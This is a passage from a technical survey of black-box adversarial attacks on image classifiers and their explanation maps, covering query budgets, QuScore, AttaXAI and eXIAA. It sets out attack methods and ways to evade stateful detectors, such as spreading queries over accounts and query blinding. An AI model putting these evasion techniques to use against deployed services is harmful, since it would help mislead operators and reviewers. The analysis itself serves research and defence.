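Many services don't return a probability for every class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore defined three settings. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees all the probabilities but can send only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top few classes. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees labels without scores. They tested each setting on Inception v3 with randomly chosen photographs and target classes. For the partial-information and label-only settings, they used the hardest version, in which the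 attacker sees only the top class.

The last column of the table uses the paper's quoted price for Clarifai, an image-recognition company that at the time charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

| Setting | What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at Clarifai's price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query-limited | All 1,000 probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $22 |
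| Partial information | The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $113 |
| Label-only | The top class | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

In the 2017 version, Ilyas and colleagues reported the same 99.2% success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries. This is more than twice the later median, which suggests that a minority of photographs took far more queries than the rest. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, the mean was only 4,910.

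Losing the other classes' probabilities raises the median number of queries about fourfold. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a dog to be classified as "wolf". If the service returns only the score for "dog", the attacker can't measure whether a change raises the score for "wolf". The attacker therefore starts from a photograph of a wolf and moves it towards the dog picture in small stages. At each stage, the attacker adjusts the image to keep "wolf" as the top class, so the service keeps returning its score. This requires a photograph of the target class, and the image has to move much further than in the standard attack.

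If the attacker also loses access to the scores, the median number of queries rises by another factor of 54. The attacker then has to approximate the score by adding random noise to the current picture many times and counting how many of the noisy copies still get the label "wolf". If 40 out of 50 do, the picture is probably further inside the "wolf" region than if 10 do. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 copies per measurement, which accounts for almost all of the increase.

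The success rates fall much less than the number of queries rises. The label-only rate comes from 100 photographs, compared with 1,000 in the other two settings, so the difference between 93.6% and 90% may be due to chance. Hiding the scores therefore increased the number of queries this attack needed but did not prevent it.

### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs, was close to the partial-information setting. It returned a varying number of labels, up to ten, with "confidence scores" that did not add up to one. The attacker did not know the full list of labels.

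In the 2017 version, Ilyas and colleagues describe an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle. They lowered the highest score among all labels related to guns until those labels disappeared from the response. For the targeted attack, which appears in both versions, they started from a photograph of a dog and changed it until it looked like a photograph of skiers. The service still labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. It also returned "snow" at 84% and "ice" at 65%, so the attack added a false label without removing all the true ones.

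These attacks show that the method can work on a commercial service whose internals the attacker does not know. Ilyas and colleagues present single photographs and no success rate, so we can't tell from these attacks how reliably it works. They also allowed a change of 0.1, twice the limit in the laboratory tests.

### Query budgets in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks that aim for a particular label still use thousands of queries. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) presented a score-based attack called ECLIPSE and tested it by trying to make a classifier label photographs of cats as "dog". ECLIPSE uses a Grad-CAM map from the attacker's own model to decide which pixels to test. It needed a median of 8,125 queries with the map and 9,880 without it.

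Research on untargeted attacks has moved to much smaller query budgets, even for attackers who see only labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, treat fewer than 100 queries as a realistic limit. Their attack belongs to a family that raises or lowers every colour value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find a good pattern of signs and doesn't estimate the size of each gradient entry. The attacker flips the signs in one region at a time and keeps a flip if the label then changes at a smaller distance from the original photograph. To save queries, Liu and colleagues choose the first pattern from the photograph's frequency statistics, which requires none. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially on small query budgets, and also tested the attack on commercial services.

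Score-based methods also continue to improve. In *GRAPE*, Suwandi and Yin (2026) fit a statistical model to the scores collected so far and use it to choose the next query. They report an average 5.4-fold speed-up over other methods on adversarial attacks.

Some untargeted attacks need no queries to the target. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, changed photographs with a single 3 by 3 image filter, similar to an edge detector, and misled between 30% and 80% of predictions, depending on the network. They optimised the filter on a model they had full access to, and it transferred well to others. They measured the average size of the change, not the largest change to any colour value, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those above. Still, an untargeted query attack should do clearly better than such a filter to justify its queries.

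Going by the 2018 figures, an attacker without scores needs over 200 times as many queries as one who sees them all, but that ratio comes from one pair of methods on a targeted task. A paper that compares an explanation-based attack with the 2018 estimator may credit the explanation with savings that a newer score-only method would also have achieved, so a matched baseline should use a recent attack.

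### Rate limits

An operator can cap the number of queries per customer. At a hypothetical limit of 1,000 a day, the median query-limited attack from 2018 would take 12 days and the median label-only attack more than seven years. The limit would hardly affect an attack that needs only 100 queries.

Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. Panebianco and colleagues concede that ECLIPSE needs this, along with a less conspicuous pattern of requests, but they consider it extra work rather than a serious obstacle. They add that firewalls may flag a sudden rise in queries. A rate limit doesn't help if the attacker has the device that runs the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which an attacker could take apart and feed as many signals as they like.

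Operators can also truncate the scores or add noise to them. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) describe this as an easy defence against score-based attacks. It does little against label-only attacks, which never use the scores. Researchers disagree on how often services hide scores. Liu and colleagues write that commercial services deliberately suppress them, while Panebianco and colleagues write that vision services such as Clarifai frequently disclose them for the top classes.

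### Detecting similar queries

An attack like that of Ilyas and colleagues sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a defence that remembers earlier queries (hence "stateful") and looks for such sequences. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which applies the idea to attackers who make a model perform a different task, describes the procedure. The service keeps recent queries in a buffer, compares new ones with them, and raises an alarm when it finds a group of similar queries. It then empties the buffer. A very short attack may finish before the detector has the full group it needs to raise an alarm.

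Lee and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this approach. The original detector examined each account separately, so an attacker with several accounts could avoid it. Blacklight, a later detector, fixed this by comparing short fingerprints of every query with a database covering all customers. The second weakness is that honest customers also send similar pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera.

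To separate the two, Lee and colleagues add a second test, which checks whether the scores for a group of similar queries depend on each other over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which makes the scores dependent, whereas Lee and colleagues expect the scores of ordinary video frames to be independent. Their detector found all the attack sequences in their tests, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with the 97% and 42% they report for the best earlier detectors.

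This is a large improvement, but a 6% false positive rate is still high for a busy service. If one in 10,000 query sequences were an attack, the detector would raise about 600 false alarms for every real attack. An operator could hardly ban customers on that basis, but it could ask them to complete further checks.

There is also good evidence that attackers can evade such detectors. The 2019 paper that proposed the defence also described a general strategy against it, query blinding, which disguises the queries. Lee and colleagues got past Blacklight with a modified version of an older attack, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks. Lee and colleagues' own detector keeps part of its comparison random and secret to make evasion harder, and it withstood OARS, an attack designed to adapt to such defences. But the four standard attacks behind their main result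 date from 2020 or earlier, so it is unclear how well the detector would do against the newest attacks that use few queries.

Panebianco and colleagues looked for signs of an attack in the finished image instead of the sequence of queries. They trained a program to tell altered photographs from originals by their frequency patterns. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, was 0.96 for Square Attack, a popular and fast query attack, but 0.50 for ECLIPSE. In a survey of 127 people, more than half of the ratings for Square Attack's images were "very much visible".

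Many of the altered images also did not survive JPEG compression, which websites routinely apply to uploads. The score for the wrong label stayed within 0.05 of its value before compression for only 15% of the Square Attack images and 19% of the ECLIPSE images. These figures may understate what an attacker could achieve, at least with ECLIPSE, which stops as soon as the score for the wrong label passes 0.5. With more queries, the attacker could push the score higher to leave a margin for compression.

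Panebianco and colleagues ran these tests on a classifier in the laboratory and did not try ECLIPSE against a stateful detector. Their results show that individual ECLIPSE images are hard to detect, but not that an attacker could send 8,125 similar queries to a live service unnoticed.

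## Scores visible, explanation hidden: QuScore

The query attacks of Ilyas and colleagues change only the label. If the service also shows an explanation map to an internal reviewer, an attacking customer who sees only scores has to keep that hidden map looking normal too. Abdukhamidov and colleagues designed QuScore for this situation and presented it in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*. The attacker first uses AdvEdge, the white-box attack that confines noise to edges, to alter images on a source model, and then uses the target's scores to improve the ones that fail.

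*Black-box and Target-specific Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Juraev and colleagues, 2022) had already described the attack in three pages, with the ImageNet figures that reappeared in 2023. *Stealthy Query-Efficient Opaque Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version with more comparisons. It replaces "black-box" with "opaque", but the attacker's access is the same.

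Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) worked on the same problem with less information. Their attack, presented in *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, uses only the target's labels and aims for a particular wrong one. They report high success rates and similar maps for every combination of classifier and interpreter they tried.

| Item | QuScore |
| --- | --- |
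| 1. Goal | Any wrong label, with an explanation map like the original photograph's |
| 2. Model knowledge | Officially none; in the experiments, the type of interpreter |
| 3. Prediction output | The probability of every class, of which the attack uses one |
| 4. Explanation acquisition | None from the target; the attacker computes maps on the source model (path P2) |
| 5. Auxiliary data | The photograph, and a source model trained on the same data as the target |
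| 6. Query budget | Up to 50,000 per photograph; later queries depend on earlier answers |
| 7. Permitted change | Every colour value, by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 |

### Starting images from the source model

The first stage needs no queries. The attacker runs AdvEdge on the source model for 300 steps of 1/255 each. As in ADV2, the loss combines the wrong label and the distance between the maps. This stage requires the source model's parameters and an interpreter attached to that model. The attacker makes five altered versions of the photograph as the starting population for the search.

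The attacker then sends all five to the target. If the target mislabels any of them, the attack ends after five queries, and the attacker has used only the target's labels.

In the 2022 version, Abdukhamidov and colleagues also round each change in the starting images to +8 or −8 before the search, counting "no change" as +8. This seems to undo AdvEdge's restriction to edges, because a colour value in the plain sky that AdvEdge moved by 1, or left alone, now moves by 8. The rounding may also disturb the map, which AdvEdge had already matched to the original. The later versions leave out the rounding formula, but their ImageNet figures are identical to those of 2022, so the figures presumably come from images rounded in the same way.

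### The genetic search

If all five images fail, the attacker improves them with a microbial genetic algorithm, a simple search method that imitates breeding. It needs a fitness score for each image, and QuScore uses the classification loss on the target,

−log f_y(x′),

where y is the original label. If the target gives the altered dog picture a "dog" probability of 0.91, the fitness is 0.09. At a probability of 0.40 it is 0.92, so a higher value means that the image is closer to losing its label.

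In each round, the attacker

- picks two images from the population at random and calls the one with the higher fitness the winner;
- creates a child that takes each colour value's change from the winner with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise from the loser;
- reverses the sign of a few changes at random, with a probability of 0.0001 each, or about 15 of the 150,528 values in a 224-pixel photograph;
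- sends the child to the target, stops if the label is wrong, and otherwise puts the child in the loser's place.

The threat model in the journal version gives the attacker the scores of all classes. The fitness formula uses only the probability of the original class, which stays the top class until the attack succeeds. A service that returned just the top label and its probability would therefore give the attacker everything the search uses. The same restriction raised the median number of queries about fourfold for Ilyas and colleagues, but their attacker wanted a particular wrong label and had to know how close the classifier was to choosing it.

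The fitness formula does not include the explanation map. Any two images with different scores yield a winner and a loser, and only the classification loss is used to compare them. Abdukhamidov and colleagues nevertheless argue that choosing a winner and a loser, instead of two good images, keeps the noise in areas that matter to the target and its interpreter. In the journal version they credit QuScore with a "dual optimization objective". That is true of AdvEdge, which works on the source model, but the search on the target has a single objective. To add a second, an attacker would need to see the target's map, as in AttaXAI.

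### Success rates and queries

Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images each from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the last two of which contain 32×32-pixel photographs. They used only images that the target classified correctly with more than 60% confidence, which excludes some of the easiest ones to attack. The source model was ResNet-50 or DenseNet-169, and the targets were those two models plus Inception v3 and VGG-19. In the 2023 tests, the source and target were never the same network. The interpreters were CAM and GRAD.

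The table shows the results for ImageNet.

| Target | Source | Success rate, CAM / GRAD | Mean queries, CAM / GRAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | ResNet | 95% / 95% | 438 / 480 |
| Inception | DenseNet | 95% / 95% | 363 / 372 |
| DenseNet | ResNet | 99% / 100% | 210 / 232 |
| ResNet | DenseNet | 100% / 100% | 189 / 189 |
| VGG | ResNet | 100% / 100% | 180 / 180 |
| VGG | DenseNet | 100% / 100% | 158 / 161 |

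On the CIFAR datasets, the attack succeeded every time, and the mean number of queries ranged from 53 to 170. The median was five throughout. Abdukhamidov and colleagues give an average of 150 queries across all three datasets in their introduction, but the twelve ImageNet means average about 263.

These means leave out the failures. If 5% of the attacks on Inception used up the cap of 50,000 queries, they would add 2,500 to the mean, so a mean of 438 can only cover the successes. An attacker doesn't know in advance which photographs will fail and has to send queries for those too. If each failure is counted at the full cap, the attack from ResNet to Inception with CAM takes about 2,900 queries per photograph on average. Stopping much earlier would avoid most of those queries.

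QuScore also counts any wrong label as a success, so its query counts are not comparable with the median of 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues needed to produce a chosen label. The 1,117 queries in *Prior Convictions* are a closer comparison because those attacks were untargeted, but they started without a source model.

### Half the images need no search

The median shows how much the attack relies on the source model. Evaluating the starting population takes five queries, so a median of five means that at least half of the successful attacks ended at that step. In 2022, Abdukhamidov and colleagues also ran attacks in which the source and the target were the same network. The mean was exactly 5.00 for three of the four combinations, which confirms that an attack that works immediately uses five queries.

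The remaining images are much more expensive than the mean suggests. Let p be the share of images that need only five queries. With an overall mean of 179.8, as for ResNet to VGG with CAM, the others need an average of

(179.8 − 5p) / (1 − p)

queries. This gives about 355 if p is one half and 879 if it is 80%. Since p is at least one half, 355 is the minimum.

An experiment in the journal version suggests that the number of queries needed varies even more between images. With a cap of 500 queries and both source models, Abdukhamidov and colleagues still fooled Inception on 94% of the images and VGG on 93%, using an average of 48 and 26 queries respectively. If these images behaved like those in the main test, raising the cap a hundredfold adds about one percentage point to the success rate on Inception and seven on VGG, and the additional VGG images take roughly 2,000 queries each.

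QuScore is therefore mainly a transfer attack, with a search for the images on which transfer fails. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, call such combinations "hybrid attacks". They classified 164 attacks on image classifiers by the attacker's resources, including queries, data and pretrained models. They also found that some new attacks looked better than older ones only because the older ones were given fewer resources. Giving one of these older attacks access to source models overturned the newer paper's claim to outperform it.

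*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) reports the two parts of an earlier hybrid attack separately, testing whether images that fail to transfer are still good starting points for a query search. On ImageNet, with a chosen wrong label, only 3.4% of the images transferred directly, while the hybrid attack succeeded almost every time, so most of its successes clearly depended on the search. Direct transfer is much easier for QuScore because it accepts any wrong label, and the median shows only that direct transfer worked for at least half of the successes. The exact rate after five queries would have been more informative than the mean.

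For the same reason, query caps and stateful detectors would probably do little to protect the images on which the attack succeeds after five queries. Hiding the scores would stop the genetic search in its present form but leave the starting images as effective as before. Most of the attacker's computation happens offline. If the five starting images come from separate runs, AdvEdge takes 1,500 steps per photograph. Suya, Suri and colleagues recommend including this local running time when comparing attacks.

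### Whether the map stays the same

In all versions, an attack succeeds if the target mislabels the image, regardless of how the map changes. Abdukhamidov and colleagues measured the maps separately, using only the images that had fooled the target. They converted each map to black and white at nine thresholds, calculated its overlap (IoU) with the original image's map at each threshold, and averaged the results.

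For GRAD, the median overlap was above 0.9 on all three collections. For CAM, it was above 0.9 when the target was ResNet or DenseNet and less stable on VGG and Inception, though all medians exceeded 0.8. The medians don't show how often the attack both changed the label and kept the overlap high. On Inception with CAM, for example, 950 of 1,000 images got a wrong label. Since the median overlap was above 0.8, at least 475 of these also had an overlap above 0.8, so the attack achieved both on somewhere between 47.5% and 95% of the images.

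The overlap is still surprisingly high for an attacker who never saw the target's map. It must come from the starting images, which the search changes only slowly. After 350 rounds, random sign reversals have affected at most about 3.5% of the colour values in any line of descent. The rest is a mixture of the starting images, which AdvEdge had fitted to the source model's map. If the source and target models rely on the same parts of a photograph, an image that preserves one map may well preserve the other.

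This explanation is more convincing for CAM than for GRAD. CAM shows a coarse region, and two good classifiers will often agree on where the dog is. GRAD shows the size of the input gradient at each pixel, and Suya, Chi and colleagues found that the gradients of different classifiers had a cosine similarity close to zero. That result concerns signed gradients, so the absolute values could still be large in the same places. The GRAD maps may also have needed little protection, since ordinary PGD barely changed them in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

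Running the same genetic search from ordinary PGD images and comparing the maps would help distinguish between these explanations. Abdukhamidov and colleagues did not do this, but two comparisons in the journal version come close. The first is with BASES, which combines several source models and adjusts their weights according to the target's outputs. Both attacks had two source models and at most 500 queries per image.

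| | QuScore | BASES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate, Inception / VGG | 94% / 93% | 89% / 91% |
| Mean queries, Inception / VGG | 48 / 26 | 2.8 / 2.1 |
| Map overlap, Inception / VGG | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.33 / 0.35 |

BASES needs far fewer queries than QuScore, and with 20 source models it fooled Inception 99% of the time and VGG every time. But its images disturb the maps much more than QuScore's do. This is the best evidence that QuScore's starting images work as intended, although the two attacks differ in more than whether they account for the map.

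Abdukhamidov and colleagues also ran the attack of Suya, Chi and colleagues. On ImageNet it had similar success rates, needed 370 to 890 queries on average and produced maps with low overlap. But its noise rate (one minus a standard measure of how similar two images look) was 0.64, compared with about 0.20 for QuScore. Abdukhamidov and colleagues describe the settings as the same, but a difference this large suggests that the other attack changed the images more. That would probably disturb the maps more as well, so this comparison carries less weight.

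Keeping the map intact seems to take more queries. Abdukhamidov and colleagues quote 98 queries on VGG and 130 on Inception for earlier attacks that ignore the map, including one with the same kind of genetic search. QuScore's mean query counts are 1.6 to 3.7 times as high, a difference the researchers call insignificant.

As with ADV2, nobody asked reviewers to look at the maps, so the claim that they are "indistinguishable" rests on the overlap scores and a few printed examples.

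### Preprocessing defences

Some operators alter each image before classifying it to try to remove the attacker's noise. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tried four such methods on Inception and VGG. Random resizing and padding resizes the image and adds a border, differently each time. Bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to fewer levels. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of nearby pixels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. The ranges in the table cover both source models and both interpreters on ImageNet.

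| Defence | Success on Inception | Mean queries on Inception | Success on VGG | Mean queries on VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 363–480 | 100% | 158–180 |
| Random resizing and padding | 82–87% | 101–249 | 92–95% | 77–152 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 96% | 442–515 | 99–100% | 114–168 |
| Median smoothing | 96–97% | 248–315 | 100% | 90–118 |
| JPEG compression | 81–86% | 324–455 | 95–99% | 133–164 |

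Resizing and compression helped somewhat on Inception, while the other two methods didn't lower the success rate. The attacker has an advantage in this test because the service simplifies each query before scoring it. The search therefore favors noise that survives the simplification, even if the attacker doesn't know which method the service uses. The ECLIPSE images that mostly failed after JPEG compression didn't have this advantage, because Panebianco and colleagues compressed them only after making them.

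Random resizing and median smoothing both appear to reduce the number of queries the attack needs, but the lower mean for random resizing is misleading. More attacks failed, and the mean excludes failures, so the images that needed the most queries may have dropped out. This can't explain the result for median smoothing, because the attack's success rate did not fall. Smoothing may instead make the classifier less accurate. An image that it classified correctly before may get a wrong label, or the right label with less confidence, once the service smooths it. The attack's measured success would then include damage done by the defence. To rule this out, the test images would have to be ones that the classifier gets right with the defence switched on.

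With random resizing, the service may label the same picture differently from one request to the next. An attacker who sends hundreds of candidates will therefore sometimes get a wrong label by chance, and that label may not recur when the attacker uses the image in the actual attack. The success rates would be more convincing if they were measured over repeated submissions of the final image.

In the journal version, Abdukhamidov and colleagues added adversarial training as a defense, which worked much better. The attack's success rate fell to between 37% and 46%, and the mean number of queries ranged from 296 to 999. They also attacked two adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and report success rates of 75% and 93%, but don't explain why these are so much higher. The query figures for this experiment can't be right, because with a cap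 of 1,000 and a median of five, the mean could be at most about 503, and they report means of 685 and 566.

An operator could also check the prediction's confidence. QuScore's wrong labels on ImageNet had average probabilities between 0.41 and 0.55, whereas ADV2's reached 0.98 or more. QuScore's search stops at the first wrong label, so it often leaves the image just across the decision boundary. A service that sent every prediction below 0.6 to a human would catch many of these images, along with some unaltered images that are hard to classify. Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge the low confidence and suggest changing the objective to raise it, which would take more queries.

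### Shared training data and a known interpreter

Abdukhamidov and colleagues write that QuScore requires "no knowledge of the target model and its coupled interpretation model". This is correct in that the attack never uses the target's parameters, gradients or maps, but the attack still gets knowledge about the target from its source model.

The most important item is the training data. In the journal version's threat model, the attacker knows roughly what kind of data the target was trained on but doesn't have the training set, and can train a source model on public data. In the experiments, that public data was the target's training set. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, a shorter account of the attack, states that the source and the target were both pretrained on ImageNet. The two models therefore learned the same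 1,000 classes from the same photographs, so an image crafted on one is more likely to fool the other.

Suya, Chi and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has pretrained models for the same task as the target, or similar training data from which to make them. They add that attacks with less, such as only a small amount of data, had so far worked only on very small datasets. Attackers can download many more models now than in 2019, when the paper was written. The assumption is realistic for a common task such as recognising animals, but much less so for a hospital's classifier trained on its own patients' scans. An attacker without a suitable source model could train one on the target's answers, but the extra queries would add to QuScore's 50,000.

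The attacker also knew which interpreter the target used. For every result, Abdukhamidov and colleagues used the same interpreter, either CAM or GRAD, to make the images on the source and to explain the target's predictions. They set the weight λ separately for each, at 0.204 for CAM and 0.007 for GRAD. They didn't test an attacker who prepares for CAM when the reviewer uses GRAD. ADV2's normal-looking maps mostly failed to carry over to another interpreter, and a QuScore attacker who guesses the wrong one would probably do no better. The target would still give the wrong label, since its classifier doesn't depend on the interpreter, but the reviewer might see a disturbed map.

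The source and target networks did at least differ in architecture, which makes the test harder than attacking a copy. But all four are convolutional networks, and Abdukhamidov and colleagues leave transformers, the other main type of image classifier, to future work. Images that had fooled one target also fooled a further network in 69% of cases on average, without additional queries. This is useful to an attacker who can't query the real target at all, but the further network was also one of the four and had learned from the same data.

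## Scores and explanation both visible: AttaXAI and eXIAA

QuScore's search cannot steer the target's explanation map because the attacker never sees it. If a service returns the map along with the scores, an attacker can measure how each change to a photograph changes the map. Two attacks use this access to change the explanation while keeping the prediction. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) presents AttaXAI, which makes the map resemble one the attacker has chosen. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents eXIAA, which only tries to make the map different from the original and needs far fewer queries.

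Pesce and colleagues give a medical example of the harm. If someone tampers with a patient's scan, the classifier may still name the right disease while the map points the doctor to the wrong cause. The doctor may then prescribe the wrong treatment.

| Item | AttaXAI | eXIAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Goal | A chosen explanation map, with the scores unchanged | Any clearly different map, with the label and its score nearly unchanged |
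| 2. Model knowledge | None | None |
| 3. Prediction output | The score of every class, for every query | The two highest-scoring classes for the photograph, and the second one's score for other images |
| 4. Explanation acquisition | A map for every query (path P1) | A map of one other image (path P1) |
| 5. Auxiliary data | The photograph, and a second image whose map is the target | The photograph, and a collection of images from other classes |
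| 6. Query budget | 50,000 per photograph; later queries depend on earlier answers | One for the photograph, one for each candidate image, and one explanation |
| 7. Permitted change | Every colour value, with no limit | Selected colour values, moved 3% to 15% of the way towards another image |

### How a map can change while the scores stay the same

AttaXAI follows a white-box attack from *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019). The paper also explains why such attacks are possible. All the images that get the same "dog" score form a surface in the space of possible images. At each image, the input gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. Where the surface curves sharply, a small step along it leaves the score unchanged but changes the gradient's direction,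 which also changes an explanation map based on the gradient.

In a network with ReLUs, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore worked with softplus, a smooth function that follows the ReLU more closely as its parameter β increases. For two nearby images p and q with the same score, they proved that

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q).

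Here h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, d(p, q) is the distance along the surface between the images, λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. A large β allows strong curvature, so the map can change a lot over a short distance.

They tested their attack on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, using the VGG-16 network and a few thousand steps of gradient descent per photograph. All the labels stayed the same. The altered images' explanation maps correlated with the target maps at roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

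### AttaXAI's loss

The AttaXAI attacker has no parameters and minimises

a · ‖g(f, x′) − m‖² + b · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where f(x) now stands for the full list of scores. The first term is the distance between the altered image's map and the target map m. The second is the distance between the altered image's scores and the original's. The weights a and b set how much each term counts.

Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a dog to get the map of a cat photograph. The attacker sends the cat photograph once to obtain its map, m, and the dog photograph once to record its scores. Each later query is the dog photograph with a random pattern added, and the service has to return both the scores and the map. The attacker uses the map to tell whether the pattern brought the explanation closer to the cat's, and the scores to notice the "dog" score falling before the label changes. The attacker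 then combines the answers using the gradient estimator that Ilyas and colleagues used for scores, moves the image a small step, and repeats the process.

White-box attacks such as ADV2 have to smooth the ReLU before they can differentiate a gradient map. AttaXAI doesn't need this step because it compares maps of images that lie some distance apart. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer network, averaging the gradient over a certain kind of random noise gives exactly the gradient of the same network with softplus in place of ReLU. The random patterns in AttaXAI probably have a similar smoothing effect, although real networks have many layers.

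An attacker who sees only scores could in principle run the same attack on Gradient, the simplest of the five methods tested, by calculating each map from score differences. But each map of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph would take 150,529 queries, so 50,000 maps would take about 7.5 billion. Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT also use values from inside the network, which the scores don't reveal. The returned map is therefore almost essential for this goal, unless the attacker has a good source model.

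Tamam and colleagues call AttaXAI a black-box attack. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023), a survey of their group's work, describes the black-box attacker as seeing only the classifier's "input-output pairs" when discussing an attack that uses scores and no maps. An AttaXAI attacker also receives a map of up to 50,176 numbers per query for a 224-pixel photograph. Tamam and colleagues suggest transfer from a source model as a way to "go fully black-box".

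### Results by query budget

Tamam and colleagues tested four combinations of network and dataset, with five explanation methods for each: Gradient, Gradient × Input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel values), Guided Backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. For each configuration, they drew 100 random pairs of images, used one image in each pair to make the target map, and altered the other using up to 50,000 queries. The altered image kept its original label in every case.

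The table gives the average losses after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 queries. Map loss measures the error relative to the target map, image loss measures how much the photograph differs from the original, and score loss measures the change in the scores.

| Network and dataset | Loss | 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | Map | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
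| | Image | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| | Score | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | Map | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | Image | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| | Score | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Map | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| | Image | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| | Score | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Map | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
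| | Image | 0.010 | 0.022 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| | Score | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last image loss for Inception is almost certainly a misprint for 0.033.

Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the map loss falls by only 25% to 34%, while the image loss more than triples. Tamam and colleagues note that in many runs the distance to the target map levelled off after about 25,000 queries, so an attacker who cares about the photograph's appearance would do better to stop around then.

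On CIFAR-100, different weights might have produced maps closer to the target with the same number of queries. Tamam and colleagues set a, the weight on the map term, to 10⁷ and b, the weight on the score term, to 10⁶. If the table lists the quantities that these weights multiply, the map contributes about 11 to VGG16's total loss after 10,000 queries and the scores contribute about 360. Most of the early effort would then go into restoring the scores. On ImageNet, where a is 10¹¹, the map contributes most of the total.

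### Does a small map loss mean a close match?

Whether a loss of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ is small depends on how large the map's values are, and Tamam and colleagues do not state in the paper how they scale the maps. Dombrowski and colleagues divide each map by its total so that its values add up to one. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, another paper on attacking heat maps, does the same.

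AttaXAI's figures fit this convention. Its map losses for VGG16 on ImageNet are of the same order as those Dombrowski and colleagues reported for the same network and dataset. Its losses are also about 1,000 times smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. Scaling each map to a total of one would produce a gap of this order, because an ImageNet map spreads the same total over 49 times as many pixels and the loss squares the differences. Each map therefore probably adds up to one.

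In that case, the average pixel of a 32 by 32 map has a value of 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. The square root of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ is about 0.00091. This is the typical error per pixel, and it is almost as large as the average pixel value. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the typical error is about 1.4 times the average pixel value. (The pseudocode adds up the squared errors, but Tamam and colleagues call their reported map losses mean squared errors, and this calculation treats them as such.)

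Whether AttaXAI's average loss of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ indicates a good match depends on the target map. If half of the target's pixels are equally bright and the other half are black, a uniformly grey map differs from it by exactly 1/1,024 at every pixel and has a loss of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, so AttaXAI's loss would be only 14% lower than the grey map's. If only a quarter of the pixels are bright, the grey map's loss rises to 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, and AttaXAI's would indicate a fairly good match.

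Real maps are often concentrated in a few pixels, which favours the second reading. Dombrowski and colleagues got losses of this order on ImageNet together with high correlations. Tamam and colleagues print examples in which the altered image's map resembles the target. But they report neither correlations nor the loss before the attack, so their averages don't show how many of the maps would convince a reviewer. They acknowledge that a smaller distance does not always make a more "convincing" attack.

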